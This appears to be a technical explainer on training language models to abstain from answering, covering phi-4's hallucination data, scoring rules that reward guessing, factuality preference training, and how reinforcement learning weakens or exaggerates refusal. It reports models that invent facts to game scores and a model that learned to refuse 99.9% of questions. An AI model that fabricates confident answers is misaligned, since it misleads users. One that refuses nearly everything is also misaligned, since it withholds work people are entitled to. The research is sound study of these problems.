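A judge can penalise a false claim only if it recognises the claim as false. GPT-4o, which scored phi-4's whole-answer pairs, had patchy knowledge of obscure facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested it on SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions. It answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined only 1.0%. Its error rate on ordinary questions would be lower, because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong. A judge with these gaps in its knowledge could easily prefer an invented date to an honest "I don't know", because the date looks accurate and contains more detail.

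Human judges have a similar weakness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) add in *FLAME* that the usual rewards favour longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims. If the labels favour a guess over an admission of ignorance, DPO makes guessing more likely, whether or not the guess is true.

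### How Microsoft built phi-4's hallucination data

Without special training, phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes how Microsoft's researchers made the "unknown" data that went into SFT and both DPO stages:

1. They took trivia questions from sources such as the TriviaQA dataset and had phi-4 answer each one several times, to estimate how often it was right.
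2. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each question, and also a refusal of the kind a model might give if it didn't know. The refusal could include related facts.
3. GPT-4o changed the question into one that sounded real but had no known answer, then wrote a refusal to it. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about "Edgar Greenwood".
4. The researchers chose SFT examples and preference pairs according to phi-4's results on the original question.

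| Phi-4's attempts | SFT answer | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal |
| Usually right | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal, and refusal over wrong answer |
| Usually wrong | Refusal | Correct answer over refusal, and refusal over wrong answer |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal over wrong answer |
| Unanswerable version | Refusal | |

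The preference pairs contain only the first five tokens of each response. This makes sense if a model's opening words usually determine whether it answers or declines, and it keeps the pairs nearly as short as the pivotal-token pairs.

Where a question has both kinds of pair, the refusal is the rejected response in one and the chosen response in the other. At the start of a stage, DPO gives the two pairs equal weight, so the pushes on the refusal cancel:

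$$\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{correct})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{refusal})\big]+\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{refusal})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{wrong})\big]=\nabla\log\pi(\text{correct})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{wrong})$$

What remains teaches the fact itself, but this also disappears if the right and wrong answers share their first five tokens, as they might if both begin "The capital of Australia is". So refusals should become more likely mainly because of questions that phi-4 always got wrong, and less likely mainly because of those it always got right. That is roughly the desired result, though the cancellation assumes one pair of each kind per question and weakens as training proceeds.

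### What happened on SimpleQA?

Phi-4 left more SimpleQA questions unattempted as post-training proceeded, which is what Microsoft's researchers wanted, but its score on the benchmark fell from above 5.4% before post-training to 3.7% after SFT and 3.0% on release.

The score is an F-score (also called F1), the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

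$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Microsoft's researchers illustrate the problem with a model that always guesses and is right 6% of the time. Suppose that training makes it decline 94% of the questions, leaving 3% right and 3% wrong. Half of its attempts are now correct, yet its F-score falls from 6% to about 5.7%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones reveals the improvement:

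| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Example, before training | 6.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | −88.0 |
| Example, after training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 94.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

The last two rows are real results from the original SimpleQA tests in 2024. The two models have similar F-scores, although GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) reports a similar case. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-72B each answered 5% of the questions correctly and had F-scores of 6% and 7%, but Gemma declined to answer 16% of the questions and Qwen declined 74%.

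Phi-4 gave fewer correct answers after it became more cautious. An F-score of 3.0% means that the released model answered between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted. If the model attempted nearly every question before post-training, it answered more than 5.4% correctly at that stage, so it lost over 40% of its correct answers. Some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a model that admits ignorance should lose.

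It is unclear how much of the change came from preference training, since the SFT data also trained the model to refuse. The F-score fell by at least 1.7 points before any DPO and by only 0.7 points afterwards, which suggests that SFT accounts for much of the change, though the F-score is a poor measure of abstention. Each DPO stage on its own brought the score to 2.9%, even though the second had far more "unknown" and safety pairs.

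The training didn't stop hallucination entirely. The released model sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" with a plausible but made-up name. This is a little surprising, because its SFT data included questions about made-up people.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

The F-score can reward guesses that are probably wrong. If a model attempts one more question, with a probability q of being right, the F-score's denominator rises by 1 and its numerator rises by 2q on average. The expected score goes up whenever q is greater than F/2. For a model with an F-score of 6%, any guess with more than a 3% chance of being right raises the expected score. SimpleQA's developers warn of a weaker version of this problem, that a model should always guess if it is at least 50% sure. They suggest an alternative score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

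Most benchmarks only count correct answers, so guessing is always worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. A developer who picks data mixtures or checkpoints by these scores will tend to pick models that guess, even if the preference pairs reward honesty. Adding a few hallucination benchmarks may not change this while the main ones still give no credit for abstaining.

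They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when q is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. If the target is explicit, one model can do best at every level of caution by adjusting its behaviour to the instructions. If it isn't, developers have to choose a level for everyone.

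Microsoft had used a rule like this when it tested phi-4 on recent mathematics competitions. The prompt offered 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong one, so leaving a question blank was the better choice when an answer had less than a 25% chance of being correct.

### Preferring the more accurate answer

For a long answer, a choice between answering and refusing is too crude, because a biography may contain a dozen true claims and five false ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, instead made preference pairs from answers with different shares of true claims. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and used GPT-3.5 to split each biography into separate claims. They then scored the claims in one of two ways:

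- A small model checked each claim against Wikipedia.
- GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The share of answers in the largest matching group measured the model's confidence in the claim.

In each pair, the biography with the higher average score was the chosen one. The researchers did the same for questions about medical conditions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

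| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat model | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| SFT + DPO, claims checked | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| SFT + DPO, model's confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

With checked claims, DPO cut errors in biographies by 61% and raised the number of true claims. The confidence method needs no reference text and removed nearly as many errors, but it made the biographies shorter, with fewer true claims. Human raters confirmed the improvement on an older Llama model, where the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. However, GPT-4 judged the Llama 2 model trained on checked claims less conversational than the SFT model in 21 of 32 comparisons.

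Training on more accurate chosen answers can also make the model less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues let a Llama 2 model look up documents while writing biographies, which raised its share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then ran DPO with these biographies as the chosen answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without documents, the resulting model made 12.7 correct claims and 34.9 wrong ones per biography, and its share of correct claims was 23.5%. When they instead took both answers from the unaided model and ranked them by accuracy, DPO raised the share from 37.9% to 41.6%.

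Lin and colleagues think the looked-up facts trained the model to state facts it hadn't learned. The model may also have learned to distinguish the two writers instead of true from false, as seems to happen with some safety pairs. After training, its biographies contained about 48 claims each, compared with 35 and 36 in the two kinds of biography written before training. This resembles the headings experiment, in which DPO strengthened a habit far beyond anything in the pairs.

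For their full recipe, they first had a 70-billion-parameter model identify instructions that call for facts, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee" but not a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For these factual instructions, they added pairs ranked by accuracy to the ordinary helpfulness pairs, leaving out any whose answers differed too much in helpfulness. They also replaced human answers to these instructions with the model's own during SFT. Compared with standard SFT and DPO, the share of correct claims in biographies rose by 5.6 points, and the model won 51.2% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval. The model became more accurate with no visible loss of helpfulness, although it tended to give less detail on unfamiliar topics.

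When a model can look things up, whether it should say "I don't know" depends on the documents as well as on its own knowledge. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) therefore uses preference pairs that rank the true answer above both wrong answers and "I don't know" when the documents contain an answer the model doesn't know. If neither the model nor the documents can supply the answer, "I don't know" is the chosen response. Thomson's pairs against invented links follow similar logic, since they reward searching first.

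### The cost of learning to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared several ways to teach abstention. For R-Tuning, which resembles phi-4's SFT data, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if none was right. Their own method uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average results on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

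| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempts that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| GRPO, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about the same share of questions, but R-Tuning lost more than a third of the untrained model's correct answers. Its attempts were no more reliable than before, as would be expected if it had refused at random. TruthRL lost only 1.1 points of correct answers and removed more than half of the wrong ones. R-Tuning refused more selectively on a Qwen model, where the share of attempts that were right rose from 27% to 46%. But that model declined 79% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8% of all questions.

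Phi-4's preference pairs and TruthRL's reward both rank a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer. But under TruthRL's reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, as with a confidence target of 0.5. Phi-4's pairs set no such threshold, so how cautious the model becomes depends on the mix of questions and the training settings. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two approaches on the same questions.

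A reward that checks answers against retrieved documents can also produce selective abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On the PopQA questions it attempted, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, the same measure went up by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, which is a modest loss if wrong answers do real harm.

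Training also fixes one level of caution for every user. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. The better choice depends on the use, since a wrong answer can do more harm in a medical service than in a pub quiz. The paper proposes training the model as usual and adding a separate confidence estimate, so that a developer can change the confidence threshold for answering without retraining.

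### Does later reinforcement learning weaken abstention?

The reward in most RLVR runs treats "I don't know" as a failure, so one would expect RLVR to undo some of this training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) measured how often the Tülu 3 checkpoints abstained when they should have, using 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, a false premise or missing information. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through SFT and DPO, then got worse after RLVR. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on these had already dropped sharply during SFT.

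The Tülu 3 pairs weren't designed to reduce hallucination, so the gains during DPO suggest that general preference data doesn't always encourage guessing. A judge can presumably spot a false premise or a missing detail more easily than a wrong date.

Training for long reasoning had a larger effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even on mathematics and science questions. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Giving one of them more tokens to reason raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention. A system prompt that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention.

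The loss of abstention comes more from the reward than from reinforcement learning itself. In the TruthRL experiments, models almost stopped abstaining when abstention scored the same as a wrong answer, but kept abstaining when it scored between a right and a wrong answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to improve a 3-billion-parameter model's refusals of unanswerable questions and its explanations of what is missing. The refusals also improved on two benchmarks outside the training data.

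The reward for refusing has to be set carefully, though, because even a small one can make a model refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tests models that search for information before answering. After SFT on data that included refusals, the models refused about 10–13% of the time. In reinforcement learning without prior SFT, a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time. Early in training, the model rarely finds the right answer, so refusing probably earns more reward on average than trying to answer.
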